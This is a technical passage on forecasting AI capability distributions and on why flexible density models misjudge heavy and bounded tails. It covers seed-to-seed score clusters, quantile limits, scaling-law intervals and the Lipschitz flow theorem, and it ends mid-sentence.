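The companion paper, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, examines whether the forecaster should also train with that rule. It gave RealTabPFN additional training under different rules and found that training on a rule often didn't produce the best model by that same rule. One family of rules raises the distances in the sample formula for the CRPS to the power $\beta$. Training with $\beta=0.5$ gave some of the best results for every $\beta$ used in the evaluation, including values near 2, which emphasise large errors.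 The experiments don't show why, so the training rule is best chosen by testing on held-out data.

The same paper tested conformal methods, which use a model's errors on held-out data to give its intervals the right coverage on average. One version's coverage was close to correct at every level from 20% to 95%. But on synthetic data with two peaks, TabPFN-2.5 reproduced the peaks and none of the conformal forecasts did. A forecast can therefore have correct coverage and still give a badly wrong probability of exceeding a threshold between the peaks.

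### What average scores leave unknown about tails

None of these results shows that a model's tail is accurate enough for a deployment decision. The expected CRPS of a forecast exceeds that of the true distribution by the squared difference between their cumulative probabilities, integrated over all thresholds. Suppose the true chance of exceeding some threshold is 1% and the forecast gives 0.1%. The squared difference at that threshold is 0.009², or about 0.00008. If the forecast gives 40% where the truth is 50%, the squared difference is 0.01, about 120 times as large. A tenfold error in the tail therefore hardly affects the average score, even though it could reverse the decision to release a model.

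The measures of calibration have the same weakness. If 1% of outcomes exceed the forecast's 0.999 quantile, that is ten times as many as there should be, but a difference of only 0.9 percentage points. The coverage of 90% intervals doesn't measure how far outcomes go beyond them. ScoringBench includes a version of the CRPS that emphasises the upper tail by giving the $\alpha$ quantile a weight of $\alpha^2$, but the quantiles above 0.99 still have only 3% of the total weight.

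The CDE loss hardly differs between an outcome that the forecast gave a tiny density and one that it gave none. The ten-score histogram has zero density at 65 and at 95, so the loss is 0.042 for either score, and a tiny positive density there would barely change it. The log score heavily penalizes a forecast that gives an extreme outcome zero or tiny density, but only when such an outcome appears in the test data. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing at least once among 5,000 test rows.

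The way Izbicki and Rodrigues converted TabPFN's output also limits what their comparison can show. They calculated its density on a grid that extends beyond the training outcomes by 5% of their range on each side, then rescaled it so that all the probability lies on the grid. The fifteen invented scores run from 18 to 58, so the grid would end at 60, and the converted forecast would give no chance of a higher score at any amount of compute. For TabICL they used quantiles from 0.005 to 0.995, which leave out the most extreme 0.5% of the distribution on each side.

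In these benchmarks, the researchers also split each data set at random into training and test rows. Forecasting AI capability is usually harder than predicting those test rows, because the planned model often has more compute than any model in the table.

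## How well can the distribution of AI capability be predicted?

Published scaling trends usually rest on a single training run at each model size, so they can't show how much a second run would have differed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measures this variation in small models, using hundreds of runs that differ only in their random seed. Other researchers have forecast scores as quantiles or intervals and then counted how often new results fell within the predicted ranges.

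### Two clusters of scores

The seed experiments trained 200 transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The high and low clusters mentioned in the first section appeared at many sizes. A counting task used 250 seeds per size. As the models grew, the score jumped suddenly with one seed and rose in an almost straight line with another.

The same distributions can produce both patterns. Suppose, for example, that failed runs score about 5% and successful runs about 80%, the two clusters are equally narrow, and larger models succeed more often.

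| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Mean score | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Most common score (mode) | 5 | 5 | 80 | 80 |

The chance of success and the mean rise steadily, but the mode jumps from 5 to 80 once successes outnumber failures. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of getting a failure at size 2 and a success at size 3, which looks like a breakthrough. There is also a 16% chance of the opposite, which makes the larger model look worse.

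The addition models behaved much like this. Their most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean score, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly at a smaller size, when the models reached three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded. Someone who trains one model per size will probably miss these early successes and overestimate how large a model must be to learn the skill. If the skill is dangerous, this error understates the risk from smaller models.

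A falling chance of success can also hide progress. In the counting task, the mean score fell over some ranges of model size, but the mean score of successful runs did not.

### Are the clusters an effect of the scoring?

A common objection to claims of sudden jumps is that the jumps come from how researchers score the test. The addition test counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of 40 digits right with probability 0.9, independently, it gets the whole answer right only 1.5% of the time. At 0.99 per digit, the figure is 67%. A smooth improvement in accuracy per digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the test score.

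To check this, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* replaced accuracy with a continuous measure (the largest loss on any single token of the answer, averaged over the test problems) and still found the two clusters.

The study also looked for clusters in real language models. Retraining these from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and continued training on mixes of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mix.

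With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most of the smaller models scored near zero. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. All 80 runs of the larger model had already reached that level with 10% MMLU questions. For the smaller model at 10%, the distribution of MMLU loss also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001), while the distribution of ordinary training loss had one smooth peak.

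The gap between the clusters mainly separates models that learned the answer format from models that did not, because a model scores near zero on a four-option exam only if it fails to give a valid answer. The gap is therefore weaker evidence about knowledge than it may seem, but it still matters to forecasters, who have to predict the score the test will record.

A third experiment trained each model with 80 random seeds to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order, and the test used sentences where the rules give different answers. Most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. More capacity raised the typical score but made the result of a single run less predictable.

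### Why some runs learn a skill and others don't

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced this randomness to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how strongly each earlier token influences the next prediction. They used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Their experiments covered five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size.

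In one task, models had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some of the smallest models never learned this. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. But ten successes don't rule out occasional failures. If the true failure rate were one in four, all ten runs would succeed about 6% of the time.

For each model that learned a task, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do it with the one before. Copying only the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the difference in performance. The earlier checkpoint therefore lacked the right attention patterns, but its other parts were nearly ready. In a synthetic task where the researchers knew the correct pattern, pushing the models' attention towards it made them learn smoothly and almost immediately.

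Models can learn individual skills suddenly even when overall performance improves smoothly. Suppose a benchmark tests 1,000 independent skills and each training run has a 50% chance of learning each one. Scores across runs then have a single peak at 50%, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. If every question instead depends on the same skill, such as giving the answer in the right format, the distribution has two peaks. Forecasters can expect two clusters of scores mainly on tests that depend on a few shared skills.

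All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading systems. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so nobody knows how often frontier models' scores would fall into clusters across training runs. Forecasters can therefore only guess whether the distribution of those scores has one peak or two.

### Forecasting when a skill will appear

If part of the randomness shows up inside the model before the skill does, a forecaster can measure it and condition the forecast on it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tried this with the ability to copy repeated sequences. Thirty transformers, each with two layers and identical settings, acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. A forecast based only on the settings would have to be the same for every run.

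Howe's signal is the strength of an attention head that attends to the previous token, a known building block of copying. Runs learned to copy a median of 975 steps after this strength passed a fixed threshold. They passed the threshold in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss had the same rank correlation, but runs passed it a median of only 50 steps before they learned to copy.

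Howe measured this forecast's errors on 15 runs and chose an interval width that should cover 90% of new runs. The interval was 300 steps wide and covered all 15 remaining runs. With the rule fixed in advance, it then covered all 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different synthetic language, for a total of 34 out of 35. An interval with true coverage of 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time, so the results are consistent with 90% coverage, but also with higher coverage.

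The interval is about a sixth as wide as the full range of 1,750 steps, and it gives the developer information that an average could not. But most of the gain comes from adding the signal from inside the model as a condition. Without that signal, a well-calibrated interval would have had to cover most of the range.

The narrow interval also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap between the signal and copying by 2.27, to roughly 2,200 steps, so an interval ending 1,125 steps after the signal would end far too early. Howe found that the ratio of the two step counts was more stable than the gap, and forecast that copying would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the signal appeared. This forecast covered all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before. For a signal at step 5,500, however, the new interval runs from step 6,105 to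 step 7,480, a width of 1,375 steps that loses most of the narrow interval's precision.

A forecast of when a skill will appear should also give the probability that it never will. Howe built a language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without copying, then trained ten models on it that could not learn to copy. The signal used to forecast copying still appeared in all ten. Also requiring an early trace of copying behaviour removed all ten false alarms.

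Howe argues that researchers can't use public models to test such forecasts because each configuration has only one training run. The ten Pythia seeds per size that Baherwani and colleagues used are an exception, but the saved checkpoints may be too far apart. In the five Pythia series that Howe examined, copying went from almost absent to strong between consecutive checkpoints.

### An upper limit on scores

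Public leaderboards contain many variants of the same base models, and their scores vary widely even at the same training compute. Zhang and colleagues forecast the top of this range instead of its middle. They used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated some 2,400 more models themselves, nearly all with openly available weights, on six benchmarks. Their limit, the 0.98 quantile that the first section described, follows an S-shaped curve:

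$$q_{0.98}(z)=y_0+\frac{L}{1+e^{-(a+\beta z)}},\qquad \beta\ge0.$$

Here $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's training compute, $y_0$ is the lowest level of the limit and $y_0+L$ is the highest. Since $\beta$ can't be negative, the limit never falls as compute rises.

The main test used leaderboard models from four periods ending in March 2025. On models from the three months after each fit, the S-curve's average coverage error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant limit that ignores compute. The S-curve's pinball loss was also 21% lower.

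An error of 2.2 points is large for this quantile. The target is 98% coverage, and coverage can't exceed 100%, so a limit that is too high can miss the target by at most 2 points. In at least some tests, the limit must therefore have been too low, and newer models must have passed it more than twice as often as the intended 2%. On four of the six benchmarks, the error stayed within 2 points.

The main exception was mathematics, where newer models exceeded the earliest limit on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark more often than predicted. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the 0.98 quantile of 13-billion-parameter models' scores on this level rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the same quantile rose from 15% to 52%.

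Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about $10^{24}$ operations. The first section's 54% limit for that much compute on the same problems came from a single curve without a time trend. A forecaster who conditioned only on compute would have given a very low probability to scores that small models now reach. Compute doesn't measure improvements in training methods, so the forecaster would have made the same error even with a larger sample of old models.

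The tests also covered only the range of compute that the earlier and later periods had in common. They show how well the limit holds for the next quarter's models within that range, but they don't test forecasts for a model with ten times more compute than any before it. A forecast for such a model depends heavily on the ceiling $y_0+L$, which the data can barely determine if no model has come close to it.

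Still, the best achievable score, estimated by the high quantile, was easier to predict from compute than the score of an individual base model. Base models trained with more compute fairly often scored lower, but the high quantile for the finished variants rose much more consistently. The best achievable score is also more useful than a typical score for judging whether anyone could build a dangerous model with a given budget.

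The researchers tested only some of the models, chosen to reduce the curve's average uncertainty across the range of compute. This gave nearly the same limits as testing every model, with about 20% of the evaluation budget, and 5% was enough on two benchmarks.

The main results concern only one quantile, so they give no median or interval and don't show how far the top 2% of models exceed the limit.

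### Quantiles for an unfinished training run

A developer who has already started training can use the run's early results. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to predict the rest of a run from its first 20%. NeuNeu receives the past accuracy on a task of the model being trained, the amount of compute between measurements, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts the 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles of later accuracy, and learns by minimising the sum of their pinball losses.

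Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. They evaluated it on runs with new seeds, runs on a new training data set, Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model that is only partly a transformer. Its median forecast was off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's loss to its accuracy, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss.

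The interval between NeuNeu's 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles contained 77.6% of outcomes, compared with the intended 80%. For a version without the token probabilities, the figure was 74.6%. Both intervals are slightly too narrow, but the calibration is good for models that differ so much from the training data.

A predicted interval could be useful here because the errors differ so much between tasks. The average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 5.3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A fixed error bar of 2 points would be about four times the average error on HellaSwag and less than half the average error on BoolQ. NeuNeu can widen its interval when a run looks hard to predict.

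The overall coverage doesn't prove that it does this correctly. A method that covered 95% of outcomes on half the tasks and 60% on the other half would average 77.5%, almost the same figure. Successive measurements of one run also resemble each other, so thousands of forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

Hu and colleagues tested one practical use, predicting which of two runs would end with the higher accuracy. NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the S-shaped curve 63.7%. This comparison uses only the point forecasts, so it shows the value of a better median but not of the spread. To test the spread, they could have checked whether NeuNeu was right more often when the two runs' intervals were far apart.

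NeuNeu can't give a probability for anything beyond its outermost quantiles. The tasks also all involve classification, with a fixed set of possible answers. Performance at writing a working program or carrying out a cyberattack may follow a different pattern.

### Intervals for the next model in a family

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) models the whole distribution of a score, using data from 285 open models in 170 families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2, on 12 benchmarks. Each family has a hidden level in each of four skills: mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. A model's level in each skill is its family's level plus an amount that depends on the model's number of parameters and training tokens. These skill levels determine the model's expected score $\mu$ on each benchmark.

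The score itself follows a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, with variance

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{1+\phi}.$$

Each benchmark has its own $\phi$, and a larger value means less spread. If a model's expected score is 60% and $\phi$ is 99, the standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points. More data would make the estimate of $\phi$ more precise but wouldn't make $\phi$ itself larger, so this part of the uncertainty is outcome spread.

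To make a forecast, the method draws plausible values for the parameters, then a plausible skill level for the family, then a score. It repeats this many times and uses the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles of the simulated scores as the ends of a 95% prediction interval. The interval reflects both uncertainty about the parameters and the spread of outcomes, as a full predictive distribution should.

Cai and colleagues tested the intervals on about ten held-out models, including Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2 with 72 billion. The training data contained smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the intervals contained the true score, which is encouraging, but "nearly all" fits 95% and 99% coverage equally well, and intervals with 99% coverage would be wider than necessary. The forecast errors for one model are also correlated, because a forecast that overestimates the skills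 of the model's family will probably be too high on many of the 12 benchmarks.

The intervals were narrow for most of the 12 benchmarks but wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Readers could use the widths to see which forecasts to distrust, whereas point forecasts would have looked equally trustworthy for all 12. The widths came mainly from variation in the outcomes, not from errors in the fitted parameters. Making the intervals much narrower would therefore require conditioning on new variables, such as a measure of data quality, more than adding models.

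The test checked only the two ends of the 95% interval together. Other quantiles, such as the 0.9 or 0.999, can also be calculated from the simulated scores, but the interval's coverage isn't enough to tell whether they are right. A model from a new family would be harder to predict than the ones in the test, because there would be no smaller models from that family to estimate its skills from.

The beta distribution also fits the clusters in the seed experiments poorly, because narrow intervals require large values of $\phi$, and at those values the distribution has a single peak except near 0 and 100%.

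### An accurate forecast without a spread

Some of the best recent forecasts give only one number. Small models often score near zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, solve this by making the questions easier in small steps, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. They then fit one curve to all the scores:

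$$\text{accuracy}=\max\left(F,\;L+\frac{A-L}{1+e^{-(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)}}\right).$$

$C$ is the logarithm of compute, $H$ is the amount of help, $F$ is a floor, and $L$ and $A$ are the lower and upper levels of the S-curve. Help and compute are interchangeable in this formula. If $\beta_1=2$ and $\beta_2=4$, half a unit of help raises accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Small models with a lot of help therefore reveal the shape of the curve, and setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for a large model without help.

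Delphi is a series of open models that differ mainly in scale. Models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations were used to forecast how one trained with $10^{23}$ would score on a set of school mathematics problems. The larger model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that. A standard curve fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low.

Using several seeds for most of the smaller amounts of compute, rather than only the original seed for each, reduced the average error over nine such forecasts from 10.2 points to 3.3. But the method fits the average over seeds and discards their spread. The largest model was also run only once, so it is unknown whether another seed would have scored 15%, in which case the forecast was less accurate than it appears.

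An interval would have been especially useful for the standard curve. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted it to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted almost 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The two small models scored close to zero, so many curves fitted them about equally well. A predictive distribution that accounted for this parameter uncertainty would have been extremely wide, and readers would have known not to use the forecast. The hinted forecast was off by only 3.0 points, so hints can greatly reduce this uncertainty, but without a distribution nobody knows in advance by how much.

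### Why frontier forecasts are harder to test

Coverage figures like those for NeuNeu require many forecasts of comparable outcomes. Cotra's January forecast of METR's longest time horizon gave three quantiles, but for only one outcome. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined whether public records could support a larger test. The audit covers 62 selected systems up to August 2026, 27 closed and 35 with open weights.

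Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. The compute estimate is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, and none of the open models has a METR time horizon. Companies choose what to disclose, so these gaps aren't random. A curve fitted to the seven complete cases describes systems with known compute, which may differ from the newest systems in ways that affect capability.

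Zhang and colleagues fitted their limit to closed frontier models with known compute, using a subset of GPQA. The S-shaped curve and a more flexible one fitted to the same data were very similar. This gives some support for the S shape, but it doesn't show that later models will stay below either curve.

The test used to measure capability also changes. METR released a new version of its time-horizon test in 2026, and seven systems have results on both versions. Costa compared the logarithms of the old and new horizons and found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If the slope were exactly 1.21, a system whose horizon was 8 times another's on the old test would have a horizon about 12 times as long on the new one. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the factor of 8 would seem to have underestimated progress. A forecast interval whose upper end was 4 times its lower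 end would also have to widen to a ratio of more than 5. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems with results on both versions.

Most of the evidence also comes from the METR programme, which accounts for 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. These results share tasks and methods, so if the tasks are easier for AI than similar real-world work, all 52 will be too high. A forecast that treats them as independent will have too narrow an interval, and comparing the forecast with the next METR result won't reveal the error.

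## Why do flexible density models get tails wrong?

Every density model assigns some probability, perhaps zero, to outcomes larger than any in its training data, and that probability comes from the model's formula because there are no observations to fit. More data moves the largest observation further out, but the formula still determines the probabilities beyond it. Two models can therefore fit most of the data about equally well but assign probabilities to an extreme outcome that differ by a factor of a million.

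### Two distributions with the same variance

Tails differ in how fast they thin out. The density of a standard normal distribution falls in proportion to $e^{-y^2/2}$. The Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with an extra parameter $\nu$ called the degrees of freedom, has a density that eventually falls only as $y^{-(\nu+1)}$. The probability of exceeding a high threshold $y$ then falls as $y^{-\nu}$, so with $\nu=3$, doubling the threshold divides that probability by about 8. A distribution of $Y$ is heavy-tailed if $E[e^{\lambda Y}]$ is infinite for every $\lambda>0$, as it is for the Student-t, and light-tailed if it is finite for some $\lambda>0$, as it is for the normal.

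Suppose a deployed model causes 100 failures a week on average, with a standard deviation of 20. One forecaster uses a normal distribution, and another uses a Student-t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same variance.

| Failures in a week | Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| More than 160 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 144 |
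| More than 180 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 320 |
| More than 220 | 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,050 |

The normal and Student-t forecasts nearly agree at two standard deviations, with tail probabilities of 2.3% and 2.0%. At six standard deviations, which is 220 failures in a week, the probabilities are about $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-3}$. A week with more failures than that should come once in 19 million years under the normal and once in 20 years under the Student-t. If the developer's cutoff for holding the model back is a probability of 1 in 10,000, the developer would hold it back under the Student-t but not under the normal.

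### Mixtures, kernels, bins and forests

A mixture of normal curves can match a heavy tail for some distance but still underestimate it further out. For example, with outcomes measured in standard deviations from the mean, a mixture could give a weight of 0.9 to a component of width 0.7 and 0.1 to one of width 2.4, both centred on zero. It has a 2.2% chance of exceeding 2 and a 0.06% chance of exceeding 6, fairly close to the Student-t. But its chance of exceeding 12 is about 3 in 100 million, versus 1.2 in 10,000 for the Student-t. Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* that the tail of any finite Gaussian mixture eventually thins out as fast as that of its widest component. Adding a finite number of components can move the underestimate further into the tail but can't eliminate it.

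An infinite mixture of light-tailed distributions can have a heavy tail. *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a Student-t variable is a normal variable whose width is random. Each width gives a light tail, but the widths have no upper limit, and the rare, very large ones produce the extreme outcomes.

A kernel estimate is a mixture with one component per observation, so the kernel determines the shape of the tail beyond the largest observation. The highest of the fifteen invented benchmark scores was 58. With a bell-shaped kernel, the estimated chance that a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations scores above 80 is about one in a million if the bandwidth is 5 points and one in 400 if it is 10. More data doesn't fix this, because the best bandwidth shrinks as observations accumulate, which makes the estimate drop even more steeply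 past the largest observation.

With binned outputs, the shape of the tails depends on the rule for the outermost bins. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024) sets the range of the bins from the data and adds ten spare bins on each side, so the distribution still has a cutoff, but further out. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) attaches half of a bell curve to the edge, and the result depends on the width of that curve. Suppose the last bin ends at 60 and the network puts 2% probability beyond it. The chance of a score above 80 is then one in 800,000 if the half-curve has a width of 5, and one in 160 if it has a width of 20. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) replaces the outer bins with generalized Pareto tails, which can be heavy.

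A quantile forest puts no probability beyond the range of its data, because it only reweights past outcomes. If $n+1$ outcomes come independently from one continuous distribution, the newest is the largest with probability $1/(n+1)$, but the forest gives that event a probability of zero. *Extremal Random Forests* (Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke, 2022) describes the same limit in terms of quantiles. A sample of $n$ contains on average $n(1-\alpha)$ outcomes above the $\alpha$ quantile, which is less than one when $\alpha>1-1/n$. With 2,000 observations, that happens above the 0.9995 quantile. The paper's method keeps the forest's weights but uses them to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail.

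### Why a bounded slope keeps the tail light

Normalizing flows look more promising, because they can bend a normal distribution into almost any shape. Let $T$ be the function that turns a standard normal variable $Z$ into the outcome. It is the inverse of the function $h$ that flows use to convert outcomes to the normal scale. $T$ is Lipschitz if its steepness has a limit, so that for some number $M$,

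$$|T(a)-T(b)|\le M\,|a-b|\quad\text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2020) proved that a Lipschitz map $T$ can't turn a light-tailed base variable $Z$ into a heavy-tailed outcome.

The proof is short when $T$ is increasing, as it is in a flow for a single outcome. For positive $z$, the bounded slope gives $T(z)\le T(0)+Mz$, and for negative $z$, $T(z)\le T(0)$. It follows that

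$$E\bigl[e^{\lambda T(Z)}\bigr]\le e^{\lambda T(0)}\Bigl(1+E\bigl[e^{\lambda MZ}\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Because $Z$ is light-tailed, the right-hand side is finite when $\lambda$ is small enough, so $T(Z)$ is light-tailed by definition. When $Z$ is normal, we can bound the tail more directly. The outcome can exceed a threshold $y$ above $T(0)$ only if $Z$ exceeds $(y-T(0))/M$, so the upper tail is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation $M$.

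To turn a standard normal into the scaled Student-t with three degrees of freedom, $T$ would have to map 4 to about 19, 5 to about 90 and 6 to about 600, and its slope would have to keep growing without limit.

Many flows can't turn a light-tailed base distribution into a heavy-tailed one. The widely used Real-NVP, MAF and Glow build their transformation $T$ from layers that multiply by one network output and add another. In principle the multiplier could grow without bound, but Jaini and colleagues found that this made training on heavy-tailed data unstable, and implementations usually cap it. *Marginal Tail-Adaptive Normalizing Flows* (Laszkiewicz, Lederer and Fischer, 2022) notes that neural spline flows become straight lines in their tails, so the theorem about Lipschitz flows covers them too. Stacking more layers doesn't help, because a chain of Lipschitz functions is still Lipschitz.

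Jaini and colleagues fitted Real-NVP flows to 10,000 samples from a two-dimensional Student-t with two degrees of freedom. They measured tail weight with a coefficient $\gamma$, where high quantiles grow as $(1-u)^{-\gamma}$ as the level $u$ approaches 1. The measured coefficient was 0.81 for the target but 0.15 for a flow, the same as for the normal distribution it started from. Flows with two, three and five blocks all had this problem. The measurements are rough, since the theoretical values are 0.5 for the target and 0 for the normal, but the flow clearly hadn't learned the heavier tail.

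The theorem concerns the limit of ever higher thresholds. For any one threshold, a Lipschitz function with a large enough $M$ could give the right exceedance probability, but the model has to learn that function from data. A sample of 10,000 contains on average only 0.3 observations that correspond to $Z > 4$, so it has almost no information about how steep $T$ should be between 5 and 6.

### Why likelihood training favours the bulk of the data

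Even a model that can represent a heavy tail may not learn one, because a wrong tail barely affects the average log score. Suppose the true chance of exceeding a threshold is 0.3% and the model gives 0.03%, with the right shape on each side. The expected log score is then worse than the best possible score by

$$0.003\,\ln\frac{0.003}{0.0003}+0.997\,\ln\frac{0.997}{0.9997}\approx0.004.$$

For a normal forecast of a normal outcome, training gains about as much from correcting a width that is 7% too large as from correcting a tenfold error in the tail. Networks also learn from small batches of examples, and about 74% of batches of 100 contain no outcome above this threshold. Laszkiewicz and colleagues note that deep generative models tend to concentrate on the body of a distribution.

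Average log-likelihood on test data is a weak test of whether a model has the right tails. In the experiment with the two-dimensional Student-t, the flow had the wrong kind of tail, but its score differed from that of the true distribution by only 0.13.

### Outcomes with an upper limit

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of it should put no probability above that limit. A normal distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points puts 10.6% of its probability there. *Adding Uncertainty to Neural Network Regression Tasks in the Geosciences* (2021) warns of the same error at zero for quantities that are always positive, including rates. If a forecaster expects a failure rate of 0.1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, a normal distribution gives a 31% chance that the rate is negative.

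Cutting off the impossible part leaves another error, because the removed probability has to go somewhere.

| Forecast with mean 90% and standard deviation 8 points | Chance of accuracy above 95% |
|---|---|
| Normal | 27% |
| The same normal, cut off at 100% and rescaled | 18% |
| Beta distribution | 32% |

Rescaling spreads the removed 10.6% of probability over the whole range and lowers the mean to 88.4%. The beta distribution keeps the mean at 90% and puts more probability just below the limit. A developer who holds back any model with more than a 25% chance of scoring above 95% on a test of dangerous skills would hold this model back under the beta distribution but not under the rescaled normal.

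Flows can make this mistake too. Jaini and colleagues note that a flow's transformation $T$ must flatten out to produce a tail lighter than that of the base distribution. A spline flow that continues as a rising straight line will always put some probability on values above 100%. Adding a final S-shaped layer that levels off at 0 and 100% prevents this, though the flow still has to learn how probability is spread just below 100%.

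### Heavy-tailed mixture components

The most direct way to fix the tails of a mixture density network is to replace its normal components. Dumitrescu and colleagues use skewed-t components, which are Student-t distributions that can be asymmetric. The network outputs a weight, location, width, skewness and degrees of freedom for each component. The degrees of freedom must lie between 2 and 100, so the tails can range from heavy to almost normal.

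One method forecasts time series that build up in bubbles and then collapse. To help the network learn from rare situations, it gives more weight to training observations in which the current value, on which the forecast is conditioned, is extreme. If 5% of the training observations start from extreme values, each of these counts 20 times as much as an ordinary one. Extremes are then overrepresented in training, so the network overestimates their probability everywhere.

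A last step corrects the distortion with separate data. For each level $u$, a classifier estimates how often outcomes fall below the forecast's $u$ quantile under given conditions. If the classifier estimates that 97% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 0.95 quantile, the method relabels that value as the 0.97 quantile and reshapes the density to match.

Dumitrescu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated process with a known density. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected loss in log score compared with the true distribution. For forecasts five steps ahead from extreme starting values, the divergence was 0.78 for their network, 3.26 for a version of FlexCode and 7.63 for a kernel estimator, even though all the methods were recalibrated in the same way. The main comparison didn't include a network with normal components, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement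 came from the skewed-t curves.

They also forecast US natural gas prices at nine horizons and compared the methods on seven scores. The network ranked first in 48 of the 63 combinations of horizon and score, and the kernel estimator in 14. When compared with three simpler models with normal errors, the network ranked first in 55 of the 63. At the one-month horizon, however, a plain autoregression, which predicts each price from the previous one, was best on five of the seven scores. The extra complexity of a heavy tail is therefore not justified at every horizon.

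Dumitrescu and colleagues trained the network on simulated data rather than actual gas prices. They fitted a process with heavy-tailed random shocks to the prices, then generated 2,000 training observations from it for each forecast. They could simulate as many extremes as they chose, but the network could only learn the fitted process's tail. Someone forecasting AI failures could do the same only with a credible simulator of those failures.

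### Heavy-tailed bases and tail transforms

The Lipschitz theorem implies that a flow can have a heavy tail only if it starts from a heavy-tailed distribution or uses a function with unbounded slope. Jaini and colleagues' tail-adaptive flow starts from a Student-t distribution and learns its degrees of freedom along with the rest of the network. On the test that Real-NVP had failed, the tail-adaptive flow had a measured tail coefficient of 0.80, almost the same as the target's 0.81.

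This creates a problem when a flow forecasts several outcomes together. Laszkiewicz and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a flow of this kind whose base has heavy tails in every dimension also produces heavy tails in every dimension. If such a flow jointly forecast a model's response times and the financial losses the model causes, it would give both a heavy tail, even if only the losses had one. To fix this, they estimate each outcome's tail first, then give each outcome its own normal or Student-t base.

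Heavy-tailed inputs also make neural networks harder to train. In *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, Hickling and Prangle (2024) trained small networks to predict an outcome equal to one of five inputs plus noise with variance 1, so the best possible mean squared error was 1. With nearly normal inputs, the median error was 1.01. With inputs from a Student-t with one degree of freedom, it was 3.45 for one common type of network and about 1,570 for another.

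They therefore keep a normal base and put the heavy tail in a final layer. If $p$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is further from zero than $z$, the layer computes

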